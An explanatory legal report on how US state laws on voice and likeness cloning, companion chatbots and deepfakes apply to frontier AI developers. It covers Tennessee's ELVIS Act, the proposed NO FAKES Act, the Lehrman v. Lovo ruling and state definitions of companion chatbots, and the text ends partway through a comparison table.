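# How State Laws on Likeness, Companion Chatbots and Deepfakes Affect Frontier AI Developers

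## The state laws and whom they bind

US states have passed many laws, mostly since 2024, on AI-cloned voices, companion chatbots, and AI-generated fake campaign material and nude images. Legislators often had specialized products in mind, such as a voice-cloning site or an app that plays a romantic partner. But the AI products that most people use are general-purpose assistants, and a single assistant can do all of these things.

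Several kinds of state law may apply to a single assistant that chats, speaks aloud and edits photographs, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all do. A teenager who confides in it every night may be using a companion chatbot, as some states define the term. Asking it for a birthday message in a famous singer's voice involves the laws on likeness. Asking for a picture of a candidate taking a bribe involves the laws on election deepfakes, and asking it to remove the clothes from a classmate's photograph involves the laws on nudification.

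All four kinds of law are output-focused, meaning they regulate a type of AI output or use, not how a company trains a model or how capable the model is. Any effect they have on a general-purpose developer beyond the narrow product they target is spillover. The developers at issue are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose models.

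### Four kinds of law

Likeness laws are based on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the use of one's name, face or voice, traditionally in commerce. Newer ones cover digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. According to the law firm Taft, California's AB 1836 (2024) forbids anyone to create or distribute a digital replica of a dead celebrity without the estate's permission.

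Companion chatbot laws cover systems that can sustain or simulate a human-like relationship with a user, though the exact definition varies by state. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), SB 243 requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is not human, follow a protocol when a user is in a mental health crisis, and give minors extra protection, such as blocking sexual content.

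Legislators have been working on election deepfakes for longer. State lawmakers first introduced bills using the word "deepfake" in 2019, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 Present*. Minnesota's 2023 law bans circulating an unauthorized deepfake of a candidate with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, even if it carries a disclaimer. Most states with such laws require only a label, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. California's AB 2355, from 2024, requires political committees to state on an advertisement that AI generated or substantially altered it.

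Nudification means using software to make a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original did not. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* reported that 46 states had some law on sexual deepfakes as of September 2025. Those laws cover creating or distributing the images, while Minnesota's HF 1606, from the legislature's 2025–2026 session, targets the nudification software.

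### How many states have a chatbot law

*Chatbot laws*, by Eichen and Leong (2026) of the law firm ZwillGen, lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii then became the twelfth, and *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) of the law firm DLA Piper, gives a total of twelve as of September 1. Only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

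In the autumn, two states that already had chatbot laws adopted stricter rules. California's governor signed amendments to SB 243 in September, and New York's signed a second chatbot law on October 28. Pennsylvania's House passed a chatbot bill by 133 votes to 70, but the bill still needed Senate approval at the end of September, as the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reported.

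Some counts are higher, mostly because they define the category more loosely. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed 16 laws in 15 states in August, including Maine's, which only requires disclosure, and Utah's, which concerns mental health chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, refers to 16 bills in some places and 16 states in others. The first figure fits Gluck and Fryc's list, and the second probably confuses laws with states.

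MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states that have enacted a law on election deepfakes. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) matches that count, reporting 29 states with laws in effect and two, California and Hawaii, where courts have permanently barred enforcement.

### Developer, operator, platform, user

A statute can impose duties on any of four parties. The developer trains the model. The operator makes a product available to users, whether or not it trained the model. An online platform, such as a social network, hosts what people post. The user types the request and often passes the result on.

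Eichen and Leong found that every chatbot statute they compared binds the chatbot's operator, whichever company supplied the language model. Deepfake laws have mostly targeted the people who make and circulate the material, but MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, expected lawmakers to extend liability in 2026 to generative AI platforms, payment processors, hosting companies and cloud providers. A federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, already requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including images altered with AI.

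One company can hold several of these roles. Google trains Gemini, operates the Gemini app and owns YouTube. xAI trains Grok and offers it to the public, including on X, a social network under the same ownership. OpenAI develops and operates ChatGPT, so a chatbot law that covers ChatGPT binds OpenAI. If a startup rents an OpenAI model and builds a companion app on it, the startup is the operator, and OpenAI is a supplier with no duty under most of these statutes.

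The law may still affect suppliers through their contracts. Orrick warns that a company that licenses a chatbot from a vendor may know little about what the product can do and have little control over it. It advises such companies to write the new legal duties and the division of liability into their vendor agreements. A developer could therefore owe a customer contractual duties that no legislature has imposed on it. JCOTS instead recommends that any Virginia law clearly name both developers and deployers as responsible for a chatbot's design.

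State frontier-model laws apply to a company because of the model it trains, even if nobody uses that model for companionship or to generate images. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious safety incidents (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Illinois followed in 2026 and added yearly independent audits. An output-focused law applies because of what a product does, so it can cover a three-person startup that rents a model but not a frontier developer with no consumer product.

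States also pass far more output-focused laws than frontier-model laws. By July 1, 2026, Babwah Brennen had counted 109 new state AI laws for the year, 14 of them on companion chatbots. Only Illinois was then expected to enact a frontier-model law.

### Four routes of spillover

A state law binds a developer most directly when its definitions cover the developer or its assistant. The main evidence of this is the text, especially the definition of the regulated product and the list of exemptions, followed by a regulator or court applying the text to a named assistant. Tobey and colleagues read the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which seems to describe every assistant on the market. Most of the other laws cover bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations.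 Nearly all have exemptions for business uses, and JCOTS cites analyses suggesting that these may exclude mainstream chatbots altogether. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies have been trying to write the safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

In ordinary injury suits, courts can also use a safety law to decide how careful the company should have been. Many states recognize negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that sort of harm. A court in a state with no chatbot law might, less formally, look at another state's statute to see what precautions are reasonable.

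A ruling that uses a chatbot statute as the standard of care would be good evidence of borrowing. A complaint that cites one is much weaker evidence, since plaintiffs cite whatever helps, and a forecast by lawyers is weaker still. Such forecasts are common. For example, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 on what counts as "reasonable measures" to protect minors, including how well a company tests and monitors its safeguards. Tobey and colleagues think the final version could guide courts elsewhere because no other state with such a law has comparable guidance.

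The third route is product engineering. A company may find it cheaper to build one state's requirement into the assistant for everybody than to maintain separate versions, so people in states with no such law get the safeguard too. Convincing evidence that a law caused a safeguard would be a company document that names the statute, or a feature that appears only where a law requires it. Timing proves little, because other pressures could have produced the same safeguards without a state statute. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the major AI developers demanding guardrails for children, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Alphabet and others to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety. JCOTS, which records both, also notes that OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits by that November.

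The last route is copying by other legislatures, which spreads the first statute's effects to more states. *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, assumes that legislators often borrow or mimic bills from other states. JCOTS names seven states whose chatbot proposals followed California's SB 243: Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington. Evidence of copying includes shared wording and sponsors' statements about where they got their text. But bills may also share wording because one company's lobbyists gave the same draft to several legislatures. Copying can spread exemptions as well as duties. California's legislature exempted smart speakers and video games from SB 243 at the industry's request, and similar exemptions have appeared in the proposals that followed.

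Other states may copy the newer California and New York laws next. California's amendments require operators to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to independent audits, which no other state required when the amendments passed, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York's second law bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chats with minors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that tracks these bills, told the Associated Press that either law could become a model when legislatures reconvene in 2027 (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, ABC News, 2026).

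### Who enforces these laws, and how courts test them

The state attorney general usually enforces these laws by suing in the state's name. The usual remedy is a civil penalty, a fine that a court can impose without a criminal conviction. Penalties tend to apply per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The Pennsylvania bill would allow up to $100,000 per day for each violation. Under New York's second law, the attorney general's suit can also lead to the chatbot being shut down and data being destroyed.

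Some state laws include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue. California's SB 243 has one, while New York's first chatbot law left enforcement to the attorney general (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). Oregon's law sets damages at $1,000 per violation, so plaintiffs don't have to prove the size of their loss. One violation for each of 100,000 users would come to $100 million.

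One defense for companies is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. How much it helps an AI company depends on whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's content or the company's own.

The First Amendment is the other main defense, and the judge must first decide how strictly to review the law. A law that singles out speech for its content normally gets strict scrutiny, and survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A law that burdens speech only incidentally, or without regard to its content, gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in 2025 when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites. Few laws survive strict scrutiny and many survive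 intermediate scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case. Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all is still in dispute.

A company can argue that a law is invalid as applied to its own product, or it can bring a facial challenge, which claims that the law is invalid as written. Facial challenges are harder to win. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, anyone who brings one on free speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

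These suits can take years, so challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. To grant it, a judge must find that the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and must weigh the public interest. Neither granting nor refusing the order settles whether the law is valid, and the final judgment can go the other way. Since *Trump v. CASA*, another Supreme Court decision of 2025, a federal injunction generally protects only the parties who sued, so a competitor that stayed out of the case may still have to comply with the law. The permanent injunctions against California's and Hawaii's election laws, by contrast, came with final judgments.

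A trial court's ruling may persuade other courts but does not bind them, and even a judge in the same courthouse can disagree with it. Appeals courts do bind the trial courts beneath them. A frontier developer can therefore learn only a little from a company's early win against one state's statute about its own position under a similar statute elsewhere.

Federal law can also displace state law (preemption). Congress may do this expressly, or a state law may fall because it conflicts with a federal one. A president cannot do it by executive order alone. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money, and asked Congress not to preempt state child-safety laws, as MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes. Several chatbot bills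 were before Congress in August 2026, but none had become law. One of them, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block states from legislating on the same matters.

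## Voice and likeness laws: when the maker of a tool is liable

Likeness laws began as rules about advertising. New York's, for example, forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and the typical defendant was a company that had put somebody's face on its packaging. Cases over imitated voices fitted the same pattern. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her. An advertising agency had hired the imitator, and the makers of the recording equipment were not sued.

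Plaintiffs have a reason to sue the company that supplied voice-cloning software, because the person who posts a fake song is often anonymous and rarely has money. The company is easy to find and may have supplied thousands of such people. In 2024 Tennessee added a claim against such companies to its likeness statute, a step the law firm WSGR described at the time as new ground.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

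Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act took effect on July 1, 2024, and rewrote much of a 1984 statute. The enacted text, which AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024) reproduces, contains three grounds for a lawsuit. The advertising clause covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to sell things or raise money. The publishing clause covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorize it, whether or not the use is commercial. The tool clause covers the supplier of "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device".

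A plaintiff who relies on the tool clause must prove three things, one of which is that the company made the tool available. The clause is broad enough to cover an app, paid API access to a model, or a release of downloadable model weights, but it does not cover a model that the company trains and keeps in-house. A supplier may therefore be liable even when another company runs the public-facing product, which is not the case under most chatbot statutes.

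The plaintiff must also show that the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The Act's definition of a voice includes a simulation that is readily identifiable as a particular person, so it is no defense that the model never played back a real recording. WSGR thought it was unclear how courts would read "primary purpose or function". It advised AI companies to forbid unauthorized cloning in their contracts and to be careful how they market their tools, so that they could show a lawful purpose.

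The remaining element is knowledge that making the voice or likeness available was not authorized. The wording is a little odd, because the company supplies a tool but must know something about a voice. The natural reading is that the company must know this about a particular person. General awareness that some customers misuse the tool would then not be enough, but a letter from the singer's lawyer might be. A separate provision, on media that carry advertisements, also applies to a publisher that "reasonably should have known" of the unauthorized use. The tool clause omits those words, which suggests that it requires actual knowledge.

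A company that loses a suit under the Act can face an injunction, an order to destroy the offending material, and actual damages. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue in the artist's place. A violation is also a Class A misdemeanor, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal practice guide. The Act treats news, satire, scholarship and similar uses as fair to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. The legislature wrote those exceptions for people who use a voice, so they are hard to apply to a software supplier, though a supplier would presumably argue that its customers make parodies.

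### Three services under the test

A website that trains a model on one singer's recordings and sells songs in her voice easily meets the test. Its only function is to produce her voice, she is identifiable, and the owner knows whether she signed a contract.

A service that clones any voice from an uploaded sample is a harder case. Its operator can argue that the service isn't aimed at any *particular* individual, since it will clone a customer's relative as readily as a celebrity. The opposing argument is that each run produces one particular person's voice, and the software does nothing else. The second argument looks stronger, because otherwise the one-singer website could avoid liability by adding a few more singers.

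Lawful customers do little to help the service under Tennessee's purpose test, which counts the production of a likeness whether or not the person agreed to it. The test therefore counts the voices of narrators who clone their own to save studio time, and of people who do so to keep their voices as they lose the ability to speak. Consent matters only to the knowledge requirement, so the service's liability would depend almost entirely on what it knew about the plaintiff's voice.

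A general multimodal model handles text, images and sound. Its users write code, summarize documents and plan holidays with it, and only a small share of its output shows or sounds like a real person. The word "primary" compares one use of a product with its other uses, and on that reading a general assistant never meets the test, however many imitations of real people its users request.

A plaintiff could reply that the court should assess each feature separately. The statutory list begins with "algorithm" and includes "service", so the plaintiff might argue that the assistant's voice-cloning feature is itself a tool with its own primary function. The phrase "purpose or function" also helps the plaintiff a little, since customers may mostly use a feature for something other than what the company intended.

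Federal copyright law gives a reason to doubt that a court would apply Tennessee's law to a single feature of a larger product. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" that breaks copy protection, so Congress explicitly covered parts of a product. Tennessee's list doesn't mention components or parts. Even a court that went feature by feature would have to find a feature devoted to identifiable people. An assistant's ordinary voice mode speaks in a stock voice, and a photo editor changes skies and backgrounds as well as faces. The features at risk of liability would be narrow ones, such as an option to put a named actor into a video, or a stock voice that turns out to copy somebody.

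The publishing clause may be the bigger risk for an assistant's developer, because the clause has no purpose test. A company whose model sings in Presley's voice has arguably transmitted that voice, and after a complaint it would know that the estate objects. A court would have to decide whether delivering the song to one user makes it available "to the public". A company that also runs a public feed of generated clips would have a weaker defense on that point.

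### The comparison with video recorders

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Film studios sued Sony because buyers of its Betamax recorder copied television broadcasts. By five votes to four, the Court held that selling a copying device does not make the seller liable for its customers' infringement if the device is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Recording a program to watch it later was such a use. The Court took the rule from patent law, which lets a firm sell an ordinary article of commerce even though some buyers will use it to infringe a patent.

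Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects fewer products than *Sony* does, because its test depends on a product's main use. *Sony* protects any device with substantial lawful uses, even if the unlawful ones are more common. A general assistant should pass both tests. A service that lets users upload any voice would probably pass the *Sony* test, because narrators and patients have lawful uses for it, but it could still fail Tennessee's. *Sony* does not decide how Tennessee's law applies, because the Court was interpreting federal copyright law and the ELVIS Act sets a different rule for a different right.

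The facts of *Sony* are also less helpful to AI companies than they first appear. Sony had no further part in what buyers did with its machine after selling it, whereas OpenAI and Google run their models on their own servers each time somebody asks for a voice, and can refuse. A developer that publishes its model's weights is closer to Sony's position. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a company that promotes its product as a means of infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product has lawful uses.

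### California and New York

California and New York have no equivalent of Tennessee's tool clause. California's AB 2602 (2024) makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and was negotiated without a lawyer or union representing the performer. New York passed a similar law that year. These laws matter to a frontier developer mainly when it hires actors to record an assistant's voice.

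AB 1836, California's law on dead celebrities, could matter more. It bans producing or distributing replicas of them in expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. It has no purpose test and no express knowledge requirement. If a user asks a company's model for a song in a dead singer's voice and the model generates it, either the user or the company might have "produced" it. If a court decided that the company had, the law would be stricter on a general assistant than Tennessee's tool clause.

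New York protects living people's likenesses through an old statute on advertising and trade, Sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. Section 50-f, which dates from 2021, covers digital replicas of the dead. Both laws apply to whoever uses the likeness, so a plaintiff suing a software company must show that the company itself used it.

### The NO FAKES Act

In May 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn and twelve colleagues introduced S. 4591, a bill that would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), and the replacement that Coons and Blackburn drafted, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), contain the same test for tools. Neither binds anyone unless Congress enacts it.

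A product or service fails the test if any one of three descriptions fits it:

1. Its primary design is to produce replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorization.
2. It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
3. The company, or somebody acting in concert with it and with its knowledge, markets the product for that.

The wording closely follows the 1998 ban on tools that break copy protection, but it omits "component, or part thereof", which weakens the feature-by-feature argument here too.

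The bill is easier on voice-cloning services than Tennessee's law because lack of consent is part of its purpose test. A service whose customers mostly clone voices with permission should pass that test. "Specifically identified" also seems narrower than "identifiable". It suggests a product that singles somebody out in advance, which a service that lets users upload any voice does not do. For a frontier developer, the main risk is the marketing description. A model with many other uses would still fit that description if its launch video invited people to make clips of a named film star who had not consented.

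A company whose product fits none of the descriptions also gets a safe harbor. Supplying the product does not by itself make the company liable, directly or secondarily, for replicas that its customers publish. The protection covers only supply, so a developer that displays the replicas itself, for instance in a feed of users' videos, would need some other defense.

A site that mainly hosts users' uploads must register an agent to receive complaints, and it generally cannot be liable until the agent receives a valid notice or court order. To keep its safe harbor, the site must then remove the material as soon as is feasible, along with later uploads that match the material's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one specific file. An assistant does not mainly host uploads, so unless its operator chose to register an agent, the operator would be liable only if it actually knew, or willfully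 avoided knowing, that it was dealing with an unauthorized replica or a forbidden tool. The operator could still avoid liability by removing access to the replica or tool as soon as feasible after finding out.

The substitute would set damages for a forbidden tool at $25,000 per product for most companies, and at $750,000 for an online service that has made no good-faith effort to comply. The plaintiff could instead choose actual damages plus the defendant's profits if that total is higher. Labeling the output as AI-generated would not be a defense. Defendants also could not rely on Section 230, because the substitute would count as an intellectual property law under that section. The ELVIS Act would stay in force because the substitute exempts state replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025.

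### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

The most detailed judicial discussion of AI voice cloning comes from New York, under a statute with no tool clause. Lovo, a startup, sold subscriptions to software that reads text aloud. According to the complaint, a Lovo employee using an anonymous account on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid the voice actor Paul Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 to make recordings "for research purposes only". Another account, allegedly belonging to a co-founder, had paid the actor Linnea Sage $400 in 2019 for what the account's user called test scripts for radio ads. Lehrman and Sage later heard an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* with an artificial narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

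The actors sued in May 2024, and Lovo asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss every claim. In his *Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken had to assume the allegations were true, but he still dismissed most of the federal claims. Copyright protects a particular recording, and the statute allows new recordings that merely imitate it, so the cloned voices did not infringe. The claim that Lovo infringed copyright by *training* on the recordings failed because the complaint did not explain what training was, though Oetken let the actors try again. One copyright claim survived, over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recording in its promotions.

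The trademark-style claims under the federal Lanham Act also failed, because the voices were themselves the product. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, Skadden) explains that the law protects a celebrity's persona when it works like a brand, showing buyers who is behind a product. The fraud claim mostly repeated the contract claim, and New York's likeness statute displaced the claims for unjust enrichment and conversion.

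Oetken let the actors proceed with their contract claims, state consumer-protection claims and, most importantly for other AI companies, claims under Sections 50 and 51. Lovo argued that the legislature's 2021 protection for replicas of the dead implied that the living had none. Oetken answered that New York's highest court had already held, in a 2018 case about a video game, that a computer-generated image can be a person's "portrait", so the legislature had no need to repeat the point for living people. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". The made-up names did not protect Lovo from these claims either.

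Two other parts of the ruling could affect general assistants. The statute's one-year deadline for suing normally runs from first publication. Because Lovo's software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices, Oetken thought it plausible that the deadline kept restarting, so a company that leaves a cloned voice in its product might remain open to lawsuits indefinitely. He also let the consumer-protection claims proceed because Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to what they made, even though those subscribers could themselves be liable under New York law. Any AI company whose terms promise users unrestricted rights in generated audio could face similar claims.

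The decision is only a trial judge's ruling on the pleadings, and Lovo raised no First Amendment defense. Lovo had also made the clones itself, named them and used them in advertising, so Oetken did not have to decide whether a company "uses" a voice when a customer uploads the sample. That is the harder question for a general-purpose developer.

There may never be an appeal. The actors filed a new complaint, and in September 2025 Lovo moved to dismiss the rewritten training claim (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge had set a hearing for June 16, 2026, but in May Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) and the judge paused the case (*Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Lovo's petition listed assets of $245,224, which is not much for a proposed class of voice actors to share and is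 one reason plaintiffs may prefer to sue larger companies.

### Suits against Suno and Google

As of early December 2026, no known ruling applies the ELVIS Act's tool clause to a software maker. The most likely source of one is a suit that Elvis Presley Enterprises brought on November 6 against Suno, whose AI model generates songs. The estate argues that songs reproducing Presley's voice violate his publicity rights under Tennessee law (Vermeer, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). Presley died in 1977, but the Tennessee right can last more than ten years after a death, for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially. The estate filed in California (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*), so a court outside Tennessee may be the first to interpret the Act.

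Suno is a useful test because it falls between the cloning service and the general model. Its main function is to make songs, and most songs don't need to sound like anyone in particular. Under the tool clause, the estate would probably have to make its case feature by feature, or show that customers mainly want Suno to imitate known singers. Under the publishing clause, it would not have to make that argument.

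The country singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action against Suno in Massachusetts on August 31, based on the right of publicity rather than copyright. They claim that Suno encoded their identities in its model, so that typing an artist's name yields "sonic variants" of that artist's work, according to ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026). If a court accepts that claim, the theory would apply to any general model that responds to an artist's name. It would also go further than *Lovo*, where Oetken distinguished between copying a whole voice and borrowing traits such as tone or pitch. ArtistDirect adds that Microsoft has offered Suno as a plugin in its Copilot assistant. A general assistant can therefore pass on the output of a specialist tool that its operator did not build.

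Frontier developers are already defendants in voice cases. In August 2026 Google and Meta asked federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI systems, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In a separate case, David Greene, a former host at the broadcaster NPR, claims that a stock voice in Google's research assistant NotebookLM copies his. In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, the argument that a complaint states no valid legal claim even if its facts are true, as Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. Greene still has to prove that the voice is his, but he does not have to prove anything about NotebookLM's primary purpose, because Google itself chose the voice and put it in the product.

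## Companion chatbot laws: when a general-purpose assistant is covered

Tennessee's tool clause probably doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant, because imitating particular people is not the product's primary purpose. Companion chatbot laws rarely exempt a product on that basis. A company that sells an assistant for writing and coding may still have duties under such a law if the assistant meets the definition of a companion. The definitions vary enough that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could be covered in one state but not in another.

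### Capability and behavior

California's SB 243 and Washington's HB 2225 define a companion chatbot by what the system can do. SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

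Unlike California's definition, Washington's omits social needs and requires that the system be "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Gluck thinks the mention of social needs may make California's law slightly broader, although an extra condition usually narrows a definition. California's wording treats a lasting relationship as an example rather than a requirement, so a chatbot that forgets every conversation might qualify there but probably not in Washington.

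New York's Article 47 and Oregon's SB 1546 define AI companions by how the system behaves. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions and preferences to personalize the interaction, asking unprompted emotional questions that go beyond answering the user, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The word "and" joins these items, so a system must do all three. Oregon's definition, quoted in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), is nearly identical.

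The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) calls these definitions behavior-based because a system must exhibit the listed behaviors. That is mostly right, but the phrase "designed to" also makes the company's intentions relevant. A developer could argue that its model learned in training to ask about people's feelings, and that nobody designed it to do so.

Each law also has exclusions:

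- All four exempt some customer service, office and research tools. California exempts a bot "used only" for such purposes, and Oregon exempts software that operates "solely" for them. Washington withdraws the exemption if the bot sustains a relationship and its output is likely to stir the user's emotions. New York exempts anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.
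- California, Washington and Oregon exempt video game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or sex.
- The same three states exempt stand-alone voice-activated speakers. In California and Washington the device must not sustain a relationship or produce emotional output, while Oregon attaches no such condition.
- Washington exempts narrow teaching tools tied to a curriculum, and Oregon exempts software used solely for education, financial services or patient care.

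### A lonely user and an assistant with memory

Suppose a recently widowed woman talks to a general-purpose assistant most nights about being lonely. She has its memory feature on, so on Thursday it can bring up something she told it on Monday. The developer sells the assistant mainly as a tool for writing, research and coding.

California's SB 243 almost certainly covers this assistant. Its responses are adaptive and human-like, and her nightly visits are good evidence that it can meet a social need. The exemption for productivity tools does not apply because she isn't using it for productivity. The main uncertainty is the meaning of "relationship", which the law does not define. The developer could argue that recalling facts about a customer does not create a relationship, just as a bank's records don't. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025)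 predicted that such judgments would be subjective, particularly for general-purpose tools.

If California's law covers the assistant, it probably covers it for every customer. The definition depends on what the system can do, so an accountant who only asks about spreadsheets would also be using a companion chatbot. A developer might still argue that a separate version sold to businesses is "used only" for work.

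Washington's law leads to the same result and leaves less room to argue over the exclusions. Even a work tool loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship and its output is likely to elicit an emotional response. These conversations plausibly meet both conditions, though an assistant with no memory would have a better case for exemption.

It is unclear whether New York's law covers the assistant. It remembers the user and talks with her about personal matters every night, so a case could depend on whether chat logs show that it also asks unprompted questions about her emotions. If she types that she couldn't face dinner again and the assistant asks what happened, it is arguably just responding. The question is more clearly unprompted if the assistant opens the next night by asking whether she feels any less alone, before she has mentioned her mood.

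The developer would also rely on New York's exemption for tools primarily designed and marketed for efficiency or research. It would have to meet both the design and marketing requirements, and marketing could be the weak point. In a case against OpenAI, a state attorney general would quote two remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that he has likened ChatGPT to the sentient AI in the film *Her* and announced that it can "act like a friend".

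Oregon's law is more likely than New York's to cover the assistant. Both consider whether the assistant asks emotional questions unprompted, but Oregon's exemption for software that operates "solely" for productivity does not apply to an assistant that also discusses users' loneliness. A developer could stay outside both laws by making sure its assistant never raises emotional subjects unprompted, but no comparably small change would take it outside California's.

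### Who the operator is

A frontier developer that offers its own assistant to the public is the operator under all four laws. The operator is harder to identify when a startup builds the widow's companion chatbot on the developer's model and sells it under the startup's own name.

SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Here the operator is the startup, because the developer makes its model available to the startup and not to the widow. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the definition as including any business that deploys such a chatbot, even if another company built it. The firm adds that these businesses will probably need to talk to the chatbot's vendor about the reporting duty, which requires a count of crisis referrals.

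The other statutes have looser wording. Oregon's law also covers a company that "controls" an AI companion, and Washington's covers a company that controls access to one. A developer can shut down the startup's companion by cutting off the startup's access to the model. Gluck thinks the references to control may widen the laws slightly. But the wording more naturally describes a company that manages the users' accounts, and no court is known to have extended it to a model supplier.

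Article 47 applies to a business that "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user. The developer runs the model on its own servers every time the widow sends a message, so New York could argue that it operates the companion for her. The developer has a good reply, because the statute defines a companion by its memory, unprompted questions and continuing personal dialogue, and in this example the startup added most of those features. A bare model with no memory between requests does not fit the definition.

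### Duties and penalties

The four laws differ at least as much in the duties they impose. New York's imposes only two, a crisis protocol and a recurring notice, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Washington's imposes the most. The table shows each law as the legislature first passed it.

| | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | New York Article 47 | Oregon SB 1546 |
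|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | If a reasonable person would be misled | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | If a reasonable person would think it human |
| Reminders for minors | Every three hours, with a prompt to take a break | Every hour | No separate rule | Every three hours, with a prompt to take a break |
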